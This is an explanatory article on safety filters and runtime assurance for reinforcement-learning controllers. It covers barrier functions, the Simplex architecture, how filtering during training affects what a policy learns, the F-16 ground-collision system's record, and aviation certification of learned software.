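# Keeping or removing a safety filter after reinforcement learning training

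## What a safety filter does, and the choice after training

A safety filter checks each command a controller sends to a machine and changes any that would lead to an accident. Engineers often use one while training a controller by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method, because errors on a real car or drone cost money and sometimes injure people. After training, they must decide whether to deploy the controller with the same filter, a different one, or none. The choice affects safety as well as cost, because a controller that has only ever acted behind a filter may issue commands that are safe only when that filter is there to correct them.

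In reinforcement learning, the controller is a *policy*, a function that takes in the machine's current state and outputs an action. It is usually a neural network. At each small time step, the policy proposes an action, the machine moves to a new state, and a formula written by the designer gives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over a run. Nobody supplies the right actions, so the algorithm finds good ones by trial and error. Many algorithms also train a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the return that follows from a given action in a given state, and then adjust the policy to favour actions with higher estimates. The policy that learns the job itself is called the task policy, to distinguish it from parts of the system that exist only for safety.

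The filter sits between the task policy and the machine. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, define it as a map from the state x and the proposed action u to the action the machine executes, F(x, u). The executed action must keep the machine safe and, subject to that, should stay as close to u as possible, so a harmless proposal passes through unchanged. An intervention occurs whenever F(x, u) differs from u. Runtime assurance is the practice of keeping such a filter around an untrusted controller during operation. The filter's guarantee does not depend on how the controller chooses its actions, so the controller may be a neural network or a human pilot. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a review of the field, also treats the filter as independent of the policy whose actions it checks.

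### A car and a wall

One example, which Hobbs and colleagues also use, is a car driving straight at a wall. The car is d metres from the wall and moves at v metres per second. The forbidden states are those where d is below zero, meaning the car has reached the wall and kept going.

A filter that blocked only actions leading immediately into those states would intervene too late. Suppose a car is 18 m from a wall, traveling at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by 4 m/s². It has not yet violated any constraint, but it needs 50 m to stop, so even under full braking it hits the wall one second later at 16 m/s. A filter that checked for collisions only a tenth of a second ahead would allow every action until the last tenth of a second before impact, well after the crash had become unavoidable. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that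 an action can violate no constraint now and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

So the filter has to guard a smaller set. An *invariant safe set* contains no forbidden state, and from each of its states some sequence of actions keeps the machine inside the set forever. For the car, with assumed braking b, the condition is that the stopping distance fits into the distance left:

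v² ≤ 2bd

With b = 4 m/s² and d = 18 m, the limit is 12 m/s. A car at exactly that speed is safe only if it brakes fully from now on. The function h = 2bd − v² expresses the same condition in terms of the state. It is non-negative for safe approaches and negative for the rest. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls such a function a safety certificate, because checking its sign at one state replaces a search over every possible future.

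For the car this set is also the largest one possible. The largest safe set is seldom so simple for real machines. Wang and colleagues work with a small vehicle on a race track whose state has five numbers, and they compute its largest safe set numerically on a grid; the set shrinks inwards from the edges of the track as speed rises. For more complicated machines, engineers either settle for a smaller set that they can verify or compute no set in advance. In the second case, they simulate an emergency manoeuvre from the state each proposed action would lead to, and accept the action if the simulation ends somewhere safe. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) says that such a check may reject a safe action but must never accept an unsafe one.

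Even that guarantee applies only to a model of the car, in which the braking deceleration b is an assumption. If a wet road allows only 2 m/s², the car needs 36 m to stop from 12 m/s, twice the distance available. A cautious engineer would assume less braking than the car can deliver. With b = 3 m/s², the limit at 18 m drops to 10.4 m/s, and the filter then forbids some speeds that would be safe on a dry road.

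### Two ways to intervene

Once the filter knows which states are safe, it still needs a rule for what to execute when a proposal fails the check. The simpler rule is to switch. The filter predicts the next state f(x, u) and, if that state lies outside the safe set S, hands control to a fallback controller κ, which for the car is full braking:

F(x, u) = u if f(x, u) is in S

F(x, u) = κ(x) otherwise

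This is the rule of the Simplex architecture, an older, widely used design for runtime assurance. Suppose full throttle accelerates the car at 3 m/s² and the time step is 0.1 s. If the car has 18 m to go and is moving at 10 m/s, one step of full throttle would bring it to 10.3 m/s with about 17 m to go. The limit there is 11.7 m/s, so the filter allows the throttle. If the car were moving at 12 m/s with 18 m to go, full throttle would take it over the limit, so the filter would brake.

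Switching leaves the policy's actions unchanged for as long as possible, but it intervenes abruptly. If the policy keeps pushing towards the limit, the executed action can jump back and forth between throttle and brake, which engineers call chatter. Hobbs and colleagues mention that this can wear out actuators and make passengers uncomfortable. One common fix is to keep the fallback active until a release condition is met. Another is to stop switching and correct the action gradually instead.

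That second rule uses a *control barrier function* (CBF). This is a function h, non-negative inside the safe set like the one above, whose permitted rate of decrease limits which actions are allowed. Far from the boundary h may fall quickly, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. Among the actions w that respect this, the filter picks the one nearest to the proposal:

F(x, u) = the w that minimises ‖w − u‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α·h

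Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes if the machine executes w, and α is a positive constant that the engineer chooses (more generally, α may be an increasing function of h). When the action enters the equations of motion linearly, as acceleration does, this problem is a quadratic program, which means minimising a squared distance under linear constraints. A computer can solve it within a control step.

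On the car the program has a one-line answer. The rate of change of h is −2v(b + w), so the constraint says

w ≤ −b + αh/(2v)

and the filter executes either the proposed acceleration or this bound, whichever is lower. Set α to 1 per second. At 18 m and 6 m/s the bound is 5 m/s², more than the engine can give, and nothing happens. At 10 m/s it is −1.8 m/s², so the car must already brake gently. At 12 m/s it is −4 m/s², full braking.

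The correction is "minimal" only relative to its constraint. At 10 m/s this filter slows the car, whereas the switching filter would not have changed the throttle, although both guard the same safe set. With α = 4, the bound at 10 m/s becomes 4.8 m/s², and the filter no longer intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the same kind of adjustment for filters that work in discrete steps. Its parameter s, between 0 and 1, is the share of the remaining safety margin that one step may use up. At s = 1 the filter only checks that the next state is safe, and the closer s is to 0, the earlier it intervenes.

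### What the policy learns behind a filter

During training, the policy has no access to the filter's inner workings. It proposes an action u, the machine executes F(x, u), and the next state follows from the executed action. If p(x′ | x, u) is the probability that the machine without the filter moves from x to x′ under action u, then the training data come from p(x′ | x, F(x, u)). The policy therefore trains in a different environment, where the car cannot hit the wall as it could without the filter, whatever the policy proposes.

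In one example, the car starts at rest 42 m from the wall and is rewarded for getting there quickly and stopping without a collision. One policy proposes full throttle for the first 24 m, reaching 12 m/s, and then full braking for the remaining 18 m. Another always proposes full throttle. With the switching filter in place, the car behaves the same way under both policies, accelerating for four seconds, braking for three, and stopping at the wall. Both policies therefore earn the same reward, even though the first brakes by itself and the second relies on the filter to brake. Without the filter, the full-throttle policy hits the wall at almost 16 m/s.

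*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this *action aliasing*. The filter turns many different proposals into the same executed action, so training provides no signal to distinguish the unsafe proposals from the safe one. The paper states this for filters that pick the nearest safe action. Such a filter moves all unsafe proposals that lie in a perpendicular direction from one point on the edge of the safe actions to that point, so they lead to the same next state and the same reward. An exact critic must therefore assign them all the same value. For the car at its limit, the critic's estimate is flat from −4 to +3 m/s². The training algorithm improves the policy by following the slope of that estimate, which is zero throughout this range.

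Markgraf and colleagues illustrate the effect on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, held at a single state. They trained a critic on random actions and then used it to update a policy 50 times. Without a filter, the policy arrived at the best action, which happened to be safe. With the filter in the environment, the policy never proposed a safe action, and even the corrected actions missed the best one. The line is flat for a perfect critic, but a learned critic is approximate and its errors may leave some slope to follow, so the result describes a tendency that may not appear in every training run.

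Some engineers build the filter into the policy as a last layer, so that the critic only ever receives safe actions. This does not remove the flatness. Nudging an unsafe proposal straight towards or away from the safe range does not change the layer's output, so the derivative in that direction is zero. Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same in both arrangements.

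The filter also limits which states the policy learns from. A filtered car is never 18 m from the wall at 13 m/s, so the training data contain no such state. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) point out in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that a filter keeps near-collision states out of the data. If the policy then runs unfiltered and brakes slightly late, it is out of distribution, meaning in conditions its training did not cover, when the right action matters most.

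### Three ways to record an intervention

How much of this the policy can overcome depends partly on what the engineer records when the filter changes an action. A training algorithm learns from records, each containing a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, describe three recording schemes for such cases. If the car is at 18 m and 12 m/s, the policy proposes full throttle, the filter applies full braking instead and the ordinary reward is r, the records differ as follows.

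| Scheme | Recorded action | Recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention left unmentioned | +3 m/s² | r |
| Intervention penalised | +3 m/s² | r minus a penalty |
| Corrected action recorded | −4 m/s² | r |

In all three cases, the next state is the one the car actually reached. Omitting the intervention from the record produces action aliasing in its pure form, because the record then pairs full throttle with a car that slowed down safely.

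A penalty breaks the tie between the two policies, because only the full-throttle one incurs it. The penalty can be constant or can grow with the size of the correction. A common choice, which Markgraf and colleagues write out, is a weight times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With a weight of 1, a proposal of +3 at the limit is 7 m/s² away from full braking and incurs a penalty of 49, while a proposal of −3 incurs a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore shrinks as proposals move towards full braking, which gives the policy a direction in which to improve. A constant penalty is the same for both proposals, so it separates safe from unsafe without indicating which unsafe proposals came close. Both kinds of penalty also change the goal of training. A policy that still varies its actions at random while it learns will collect penalties near the limit, and it may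 come to brake earlier than the task requires. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) observe in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an optimal policy under such a penalty would never propose an action that needs correcting, but that training is not guaranteed to reach that policy in practice.

Recording the corrected action keeps the data accurate, because the car did brake and the reward did follow from braking. However, *on-policy* algorithms assume that the current policy chose every recorded action, and the filter chose this one. *Off-policy* algorithms can use actions from other sources, so Krasowski and colleagues expect the scheme to suit them better. With either type of algorithm, the records contain no entry for full throttle at the limit, so the critic has to estimate its value without data on that action. Hamilton and colleagues describe a further scheme, which they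 left for future work, that would add a simulated outcome of the rejected action to the data. Of the four schemes, only this one would let the policy learn from a crash.

### Same filter, no filter, another filter

Keeping the same filter preserves the safety guarantee regardless of what the policy has learned, so the full-throttle policy still stops at the wall. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers who retrain the policy don't have to verify the filter again, because its proof doesn't refer to the policy. They still ask for some confidence in the controller itself. Performance is another reason to keep the filter. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues argue that a policy should train on the system that will run, including the filter, because a controller designed without accounting for its filter tends to push against it and chatter.

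The drawback of keeping the filter is that it has to work at every control step for the life of the machine. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists the requirements: an answer before the control deadline, fresh estimates of the state, a feasible alternative to the rejected action, and a fallback for when the optimisation fails. Stale data alone can invalidate the car's guarantee. At 12 m/s, a distance reading that is a tenth of a second old is 1.2 m too long, so a car that seems to be exactly at its limit is already over it.

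Removing the filter after training is meant to save all of that. The filter is then used only to prevent crashes while the policy learns. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, want to remove it from humanoid robots, which have little computing power to spare and noisy estimates of their own state. Gadipudi and colleagues want to remove it from teams of robots. A joint filter needs the state and proposed action of every robot, and it has a constraint for every pair, so three robots need three constraints and twenty need 190. A designer may also hope for better performance, because a filter that enforces a cautious safe set blocks some good actions. These benefits all depend on the policy having learned to do what the filter did. Hamilton and colleagues call a policy dependent on its filter if its return and success fall significantly when they test it without one.

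A replacement filter can be stricter or looser than the original. An engineer who expects wet roads may assume b = 3, and the new filter then takes over from the full-throttle policy 21 m from the wall instead of 18, which adds about half a second to the car's 42 m run. After an upgrade to brakes that deliver 6 m/s², a looser filter can wait until 14 m and shorten the run by about half a second. Other replacements use a smoother correction instead of a switch, or a check that needs less computation instead of a large optimisation. As long as the new filter is valid for the real machine, it still prevents the collision, but it changes the policy's environment. With the better brakes, the car arrives 14 m from the wall at 13 m/s, a state that the old filter never let it reach in training.

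## Simplex and the F-16 ground-collision system: filters built to stay

The engineers who devised the Simplex architecture at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s expected to replace the controller often and keep the filter in place. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, wanted a plant to keep running while its owners upgraded the ordinary software that controlled it. One of their examples is a factory whose researchers had demonstrated a better process on a pilot plant. The line manager refused to install it because the technician who wrote the control code had left, and the last attempt to modify that code had stopped production and cost thousands of dollars.

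The standard protection at the time was to run the same software on several computers and take a majority vote. This protects against a broken computer but not against a software bug, because every copy has the same bug. Voting also leads to what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the two faulty computers outvote the third. Simplex avoids this by letting controllers output different actions and checking the state of the plant. Any controller may stay in control as long as the plant remains within its permitted states.

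A new controller took over in stages. It first ran alongside the old one on live measurements, while the system monitored its output without using it. Once the output had settled, the system turned the old controller off and the new one on. On machines that cannot just stop when something goes wrong, a separate safety unit handled all communication between the new program and the hardware. Engineers could give that unit a higher priority on the processor, so that a new program stuck in a loop would not use up the computing time it needed. In a demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote its control software and added any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

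They did foresee that a new component might need safety checks and detailed monitoring at first, which would reduce performance somewhat, and that engineers could scale these back as the component's risk fell. This is an early version of the argument for removing a filter once a controller has been shown to be safe. But a year without accidents behind a safety unit is evidence of lower risk only if someone has also counted how often the unit intervened.

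Sha (2001) later gave the idea its slogan, "using simplicity to control complexity", and questioned whether diverse versions of a program make a system robust. The usual illustration is sorting a list. A fast, complicated routine sorts it, and a short check confirms that the output is in order and contains the same items. If the check fails, a slow routine that is simple enough to verify sorts the list again. The final output is correct whatever the fast routine did. With a machine, a crash can't be undone, so the check has to come before the action and establish that the slow, simple option will still work afterwards.

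### The region from which the fallback can recover

In Simplex, the decision logic chooses between the untrusted controller and the fallback. In *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) derive this logic from the machine's path through its possible states, and the logic chooses again in every sampling period. The choice depends on the *recovery region*, the set of states from which this fallback keeps the machine safe. This region is an invariant safe set tied to one controller, and it may be much smaller than the largest invariant safe set because a better fallback might keep the machine safe from more states.

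For a car that brakes, the stopping distance gives the region directly. The fallback for a pole balanced upright must keep working for as long as the pole stands, because the pole has no brakes. For such machines, engineers use a *Lyapunov function*, a number V computed from the state. V is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, and it never rises while the fallback is in control. The energy of a ball rolling in a bowl with friction behaves like this. So if V starts at or below some level c, it stays at or below c.

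Take a pole about a metre long on a motorised hinge. Let θ be its lean in radians and ω the rate at which the lean grows. For small leans, gravity accelerates the fall by about 10θ, and the motor adds an acceleration u:

dω/dt = 10θ + u

Suppose the fallback sets u = −14θ − 4ω. The pole then obeys dω/dt = −4θ − 4ω, and V = 4θ² + ω² is a suitable function, because

dV/dt = 8θω + 2ω(−4θ − 4ω) = −8ω²

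which is never positive. The designer now looks for the largest c that respects the machine's limits. If the lean must stay below 0.3 radians, c can be at most 4 × 0.3² = 0.36. Within that region the fallback's command never exceeds 4.84 rad/s², so a motor that delivers 5 is strong enough. The recovery region is therefore 4θ² + ω² ≤ 0.36. With a motor that delivers only 4, the region would shrink to about 0.25.

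Suppose the pole leans by 0.2 radians and is falling outwards at 0.4 rad/s, so V is 0.32. The decision logic predicts the next state, 0.02 seconds ahead. If the untrusted controller proposes a full push outwards, the predicted V is about 0.46, and the logic switches to the fallback. If the controller proposes a gentle push back of 2 rad/s², the predicted V is about 0.33, and the logic allows it.

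The region leaves out some states from which the fallback could recover. A pole leaning by 0.2 radians and falling at 0.5 rad/s has V = 0.41, which puts it outside, yet the fallback would stop it at a lean of 0.26. To leave out fewer such states, designers have a computer search for the function that gives the largest region. By 2000 the institute had used such a search, based on matrix inequalities, to design a fallback for landing an F-16 automatically. *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, by Yang, Islam and colleagues, uses a related kind of function to find the region for machines whose equations change between modes of operation. Another weakness is that a V that never rises does not show how soon the machine will get back on course. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, observe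 that existing methods of designing the fallback set no real-time deadline for this.

### Why the untrusted controller needs no proof

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives an inductive argument for safety, based on a recovery region R. R contains no forbidden state, and from any state in R the fallback leads to another state in R. The machine starts in R. At each step, the decision logic runs the untrusted controller only if the next state would be in R, and otherwise runs the fallback. The machine therefore stays in R and never reaches a forbidden state.

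This proof doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works, so it holds even if an intruder has taken over that controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a test of that case on microgrids (small local power networks) in a high-fidelity simulator. The system stayed safe under adversarial attacks on its neural controller.

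The proof's assumptions all concern the other parts of the system. They are that the model is accurate, the measurements are current, the answer arrives in time, the machine starts inside R, and the forbidden states have not changed since the designer computed R. If a new obstacle appears inside R, the fallback may drive straight into it, and the proof no longer applies until someone computes a new region.

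### A common switching rule that fails

R can be hard to compute, so many designs use a simpler rule. They simulate the machine a short time ahead under the untrusted controller and switch to the fallback only if the simulation reaches a forbidden state. Miller and colleagues use a three-state machine to show that this rule does not guarantee safety.

The machine has three states, *start*, *doomed* and *crash*. It begins in *start*, where the fallback would keep it and the untrusted controller would move it to *doomed*. From *doomed*, both controllers lead to *crash*. A rule that looks one step ahead allows the move to *doomed* because that state is not forbidden. At the next step, the untrusted controller would cause a crash, so the rule switches to the fallback, which crashes too. The correct recovery region contains only *start*, so a rule based on that region would have rejected the first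 move.

Looking further ahead doesn't solve this in general. A rule that checks ten steps ahead still fails if the chain of doomed states between *start* and *crash* is longer. For a particular machine, a long enough horizon can work. The car approaching the wall at 20 m/s covers its 50 m stopping distance in 2.5 seconds, so a 2.5-second forecast gives just enough warning. But an engineer has to work out the stopping distance to choose that horizon, and the stopping distance already gives the recovery region.

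Miller and colleagues also show that the correct rule can reduce performance. In a modified version of the example, the untrusted controller leads from *doomed* back to *start*, while the fallback still leads from *doomed* to *crash*. The recovery region again contains only *start*, so the correct rule never lets the untrusted controller act. Yet a machine that always used the untrusted controller would move back and forth between the two states forever without crashing. Recovering the lost performance would mean relying on the untrusted controller in *doomed*, where the fallback cannot prevent a crash, and Simplex was meant to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

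The failures also occurred in simulation. In a cruise-control task, a car followed another under one of two lookahead rules, one based on single simulations and the other on a computed envelope of all reachable states. Out of three sets of starting conditions, the car came closer than the minimum distance in two under the first rule and in one under the second. This may have happened because some runs began outside the recoverable set, which Miller and colleagues had computed and used for this task. The proof covers only runs that begin inside the set, and the variations changed the follower's starting position and speed.

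Their own method learns the switching rule by reinforcement learning. The learner receives a reward whenever the untrusted controller is in use and a penalty for reaching a forbidden state, with the penalty set higher than the total reward possible in a run. With a reward of 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.995 and runs of 400 steps, their formula gives a penalty of about 1,500. In 100 randomised scenarios with a simulated aircraft following a leader among obstacles, the learned rule used the untrusted controller 89% of the time, compared with 48% for the rule based on reachable states, and neither caused a violation. With ground-style dynamics and an obstacle in the path, the learned rule used the untrusted controller less than the reachability rule did, 53% of the time compared with 78%.

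The theorem behind this method guarantees safety for a switching rule that is exactly optimal under the modified rewards. A trained network only approximates such a rule, so the evidence for its safety comes from the tests it has passed. That may be acceptable for some machines, but the whole argument for Simplex depended on the switching rule being simple, and this method replaces that rule with a learned one.

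### Handing control back to a retrained policy

In the original Simplex design, a controller that proposed one unrecoverable action lost control until a person re-enabled it. This works for a software upgrade, where a rejected action probably means a bug, but less well for a learned policy, which may perform well overall and still go wrong in one run out of twenty. The machine would spend much of its time under a fallback controller that can do little except keep it safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) therefore adds a rule for handing control back to the policy and a way to retrain it while the fallback is in charge.

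To prevent chatter, the handback rule has to be stricter than the takeover rule. Switching freely between two controllers can even destabilise a machine that either would keep stable alone. For example, Phan and colleagues' simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 m/s and brakes at 1.6 m/s², so it needs at most 0.2 m to stop. The fallback takes over when the next step would bring the rover closer to an obstacle than its braking distance plus a 0.21 m margin, or 0.41 m at top speed. It brakes to a halt, turns to a random safe heading and drives off. The policy regains control once every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away, far enough to rule out another takeover for four steps. A badly chosen handback distance may waste time, but it cannot cause a collision, because the takeover check still applies.

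While the fallback drives, the policy keeps proposing actions that the rover does not execute. A simulator predicts the state each action would have led to, and the training algorithm receives the action, the predicted state and a reward. An unrecoverable action brings a penalty of 20,000, twice the 10,000 earned for reaching the target. Hamilton and colleagues later left a similar recording scheme for future work.

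An experiment by Phan and colleagues gave them a reason to put rejected actions into the training data. They trained policies on a simulated inverted pendulum, using two learning algorithms for a million steps each. In one version, whenever the policy proposed an unrecoverable action, the system executed and recorded the fallback's action instead, and the run continued. In the other, the system recorded the policy's own proposal with a penalty, and the fallback brought the run to a safe end. They then tested each policy from 1,000 starting states, stopping each test at the first unrecoverable proposal. The policies trained on corrected actions failed every test, after about 15 steps on average, while those trained with penalties lasted the full 500 steps every time. Policies also failed every test when training replaced bad proposals with random safe actions instead of the fallback's.

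One would expect this result when the training record contains no rejected actions. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the two versions also differed in whether the run continued after a rejection. The comparison also covers only one small simulated machine.

The rover gives a better idea of what retraining can do for a policy that already works fairly well. Phan and colleagues ran the policy behind the filter from 10,000 random starting points. The fallback took over in 456 of these runs and drove for a total of 70,974 steps, each producing one policy update. They then tested the policy without the filter from 1,000 starting points at several stages of retraining.

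| Updates during operation | Reached the target | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| 50,000 | 907 | 43 | 50 |
| 71,000 | 970 | 8 | 22 |

Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues argue that retraining in operation concentrates on the states the machine actually visits. Even so, the best version proposed an unrecoverable action in eight runs out of 1,000, on the same obstacle course it had trained on. An engineer could reasonably expect such a policy to need its filter far less often, but that rate of potential collisions makes a weak case for removing the filter.

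A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, a controller that doses insulin for people with type 1 diabetes. An excessive dose can't be undone, so the fallback can only switch the pump off, and must do so before blood glucose is bound to fall below 4 mmol/L. Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the policy's initial training early. The policy then triggered the fallback in 250 of its first 400 runs and in none of the following 9,600. When each policy was tested alone from 1,000 starting states, the initial one proposed an unrecoverable action every time and the retrained one never did. The improvement took only 61 updates, which suggests that the undertrained policy's faults were easy to correct but is weaker evidence about the rare faults that remain in a well-trained policy.

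### A filter around a pilot

The best record of a safety filter in service comes from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which has the same structure as Simplex. The pilot is the untrusted controller, an automatic climb is the fallback, and a computer decides when to switch.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article for the US Air Force's magazine, describes one intervention by the F-16 ground-collision system. A student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and the jet fell from above three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. The instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, called "Two recover" over the radio and got no response. The jet then rolled upright, pulled into a 5-g climb and levelled off. O'Sullivan did not know at first whether the student had woken up or the system had acted, but the recording from the head-up display later showed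 that the system had.

The F-16's ground-collision system uses the aircraft's altitude and satellite navigation position to predict its path, then compares that path with an onboard digital map of the terrain. If a crash is likely, it first prompts the pilot to pull away. If the pilot does nothing, it flies the manoeuvre itself and then returns control. Lockheed Martin, the aircraft's maker, says in *Auto GCAS* that the system also takes the jet's performance into account, that it acts at the last instant, and that the pilot can override it.

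The performance data matter because the height needed for a recovery varies widely. When a jet diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s pulls 5 g, roughly 4 g go into curving its path upwards, with a radius of about 1,000 m. The jet loses some 300 m before it is level, plus another 140 m if it first needs a second to roll upright. In a 10-degree descent at the same speed, the whole recovery, including the roll, takes about 50 m. At 200 m above flat ground, the jet in the steep dive can no longer pull up in time, while the one in the shallow descent has plenty of room. A fixed minimum altitude would either trigger the recovery too late in steep dives or make low flying impossible.

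F-16 pilots have to fly low as part of their job, so the designers gave the system three requirements in a strict order, which Shapiro lists as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". The first forbids the system to lose control of the aircraft, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger. The second requires it not to disrupt low-level missions, weapon delivery, combat manoeuvres and close formation flight. Preventing a collision comes third, which reverses the usual priorities for a safety filter. Taken literally, the order means the system should allow some crashes that it could prevent only by breaking one of the first two requirements.

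A practical argument for the order is that pilots can override the system, and may do so if they have learned to expect needless climbs. But a filter that acts only at the last instant leaves little spare height if the terrain map is wrong or the jet responds more slowly than the model predicts.

### The record of saves

The Air Force Research Laboratory had a working version of the ground-collision system in the early 1990s, but the programme stopped because accident data seemed to show little need for it. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data lacked the flying hours needed to turn accident counts into rates. With the hours added, the data showed that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated, rather than because of combat or mechanical failure. Mapes estimated that each dollar spent on the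 system would save $65 worth of aircraft. Flight tests ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, and the system entered service in late 2014.

By the middle of 2016, according to Shapiro, the F-16 ground-collision system had saved four pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin gives the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither total is dated, and Lockheed Martin describes installations in 2019 and 2020 as still planned, so the current number may well be higher. In 2016 the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and 14 aircraft over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet. The number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast.

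Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the system, which is not always clear. In one case that Lockheed Martin describes, the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder than the system had. Still, an unconscious or disoriented pilot seldom survives these situations without help. Flights of an undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. A 2001 crash killed a photographer and a pilot from the squadron that tested the system. Their jet did not have it, and Air Force Reserve Command quotes the squadron's commander as saying that an automatic recovery could have saved them.

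How far this record applies to a learned policy depends on the policy's demand rate, which is how often per hour it proposes an action that would cause harm without the filter. F-16 pilots have a very low demand rate, with about a dozen saves in years of flying on more than 600 aircraft. The test campaign is better evidence about heavy use, since it included 1,670 recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real ones, the true failure rate could still be up to about 0.18% per recovery, at 95% confidence. That would be excellent protection for a pilot who needs the system once in a career, but at the same rate a policy that relied on it ten times an hour could crash about every 56 hours. Because aviation certification is concerned with failures per flight hour, a filter that is good enough for a pilot may be too weak for a policy that learned to rely on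 it.

The armed forces are keeping the filter on piloted aircraft and extending it to more types. The F-35 received it in 2019. The U.S. Navy will begin fitting it to its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a similar system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. The expense continues after installation because the hardware needs upkeep for as long as the aircraft fly. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows avionics staff at a base in New Mexico working on the system's F-16 components in March 2026, more than eleven years after it entered service.

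## What aviation certification asks of a filter, and of a policy without one

An engineer who wants to fly a learned policy on a civil aircraft must give the aviation authority a reason to accept it. The usual reason is a record of how engineers developed the software, and a long test record might be another. Where a failure could destroy the aircraft, neither is yet enough for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so the engineer has to rely on the safety filter.

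### Assurance levels

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and its counterparts elsewhere require more rigour when a failure could cause more harm. Engineers first assess what would happen to the aircraft if a function failed. The worst outcome determines the function's design assurance level, from A to E. For large aircraft, there is also a customary limit on how often failures of each severity may occur.

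| Worst outcome of a failure | Level | Usual limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ |
| Minor | D | 10⁻³ |
| No safety effect | E | none |

These limits apply to the whole function, including hardware. For software, authorities accept evidence of careful development in place of a measured failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, sets out how much evidence each level requires. At level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At level B, they must also exercise every outcome of every decision, and at level A, they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome on its own. Engineers must also trace the code back, through layers of requirements, to what the aircraft needs.

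A neural network passes the coverage tests almost automatically. Its code multiplies and adds in the same order for every input, so a few test inputs will run nearly all of it without showing whether the trained weights are any good. Tracing fails altogether, because a network may have thousands of weights and none of them corresponds to a requirement. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024) explains that designers cannot derive requirements for the inside of a network because training produced it.

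The FAA still expects its regulations to work for learned systems. These require a system to perform its intended function and its failures to be acceptable, however engineers built it. But the agency lacks an agreed method of showing that a trained network meets these requirements. It wants companies to gain experience on less critical functions first, and it suggests that level D may be appropriate on a small drone even for a system that could cause loss of control.

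### Machine-learning guidance in 2026

Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to fill this gap. Their draft standard is called both ARP6983 and ED-324. According to the committee's slides (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025), the first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers, and only networks that stay fixed once in service. It goes no higher than level C, so engineers cannot use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic. The committee has left reinforcement learning to a second issue.

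Even the first issue of the standard is late. SAE's first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's status page for the working group, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A separate analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

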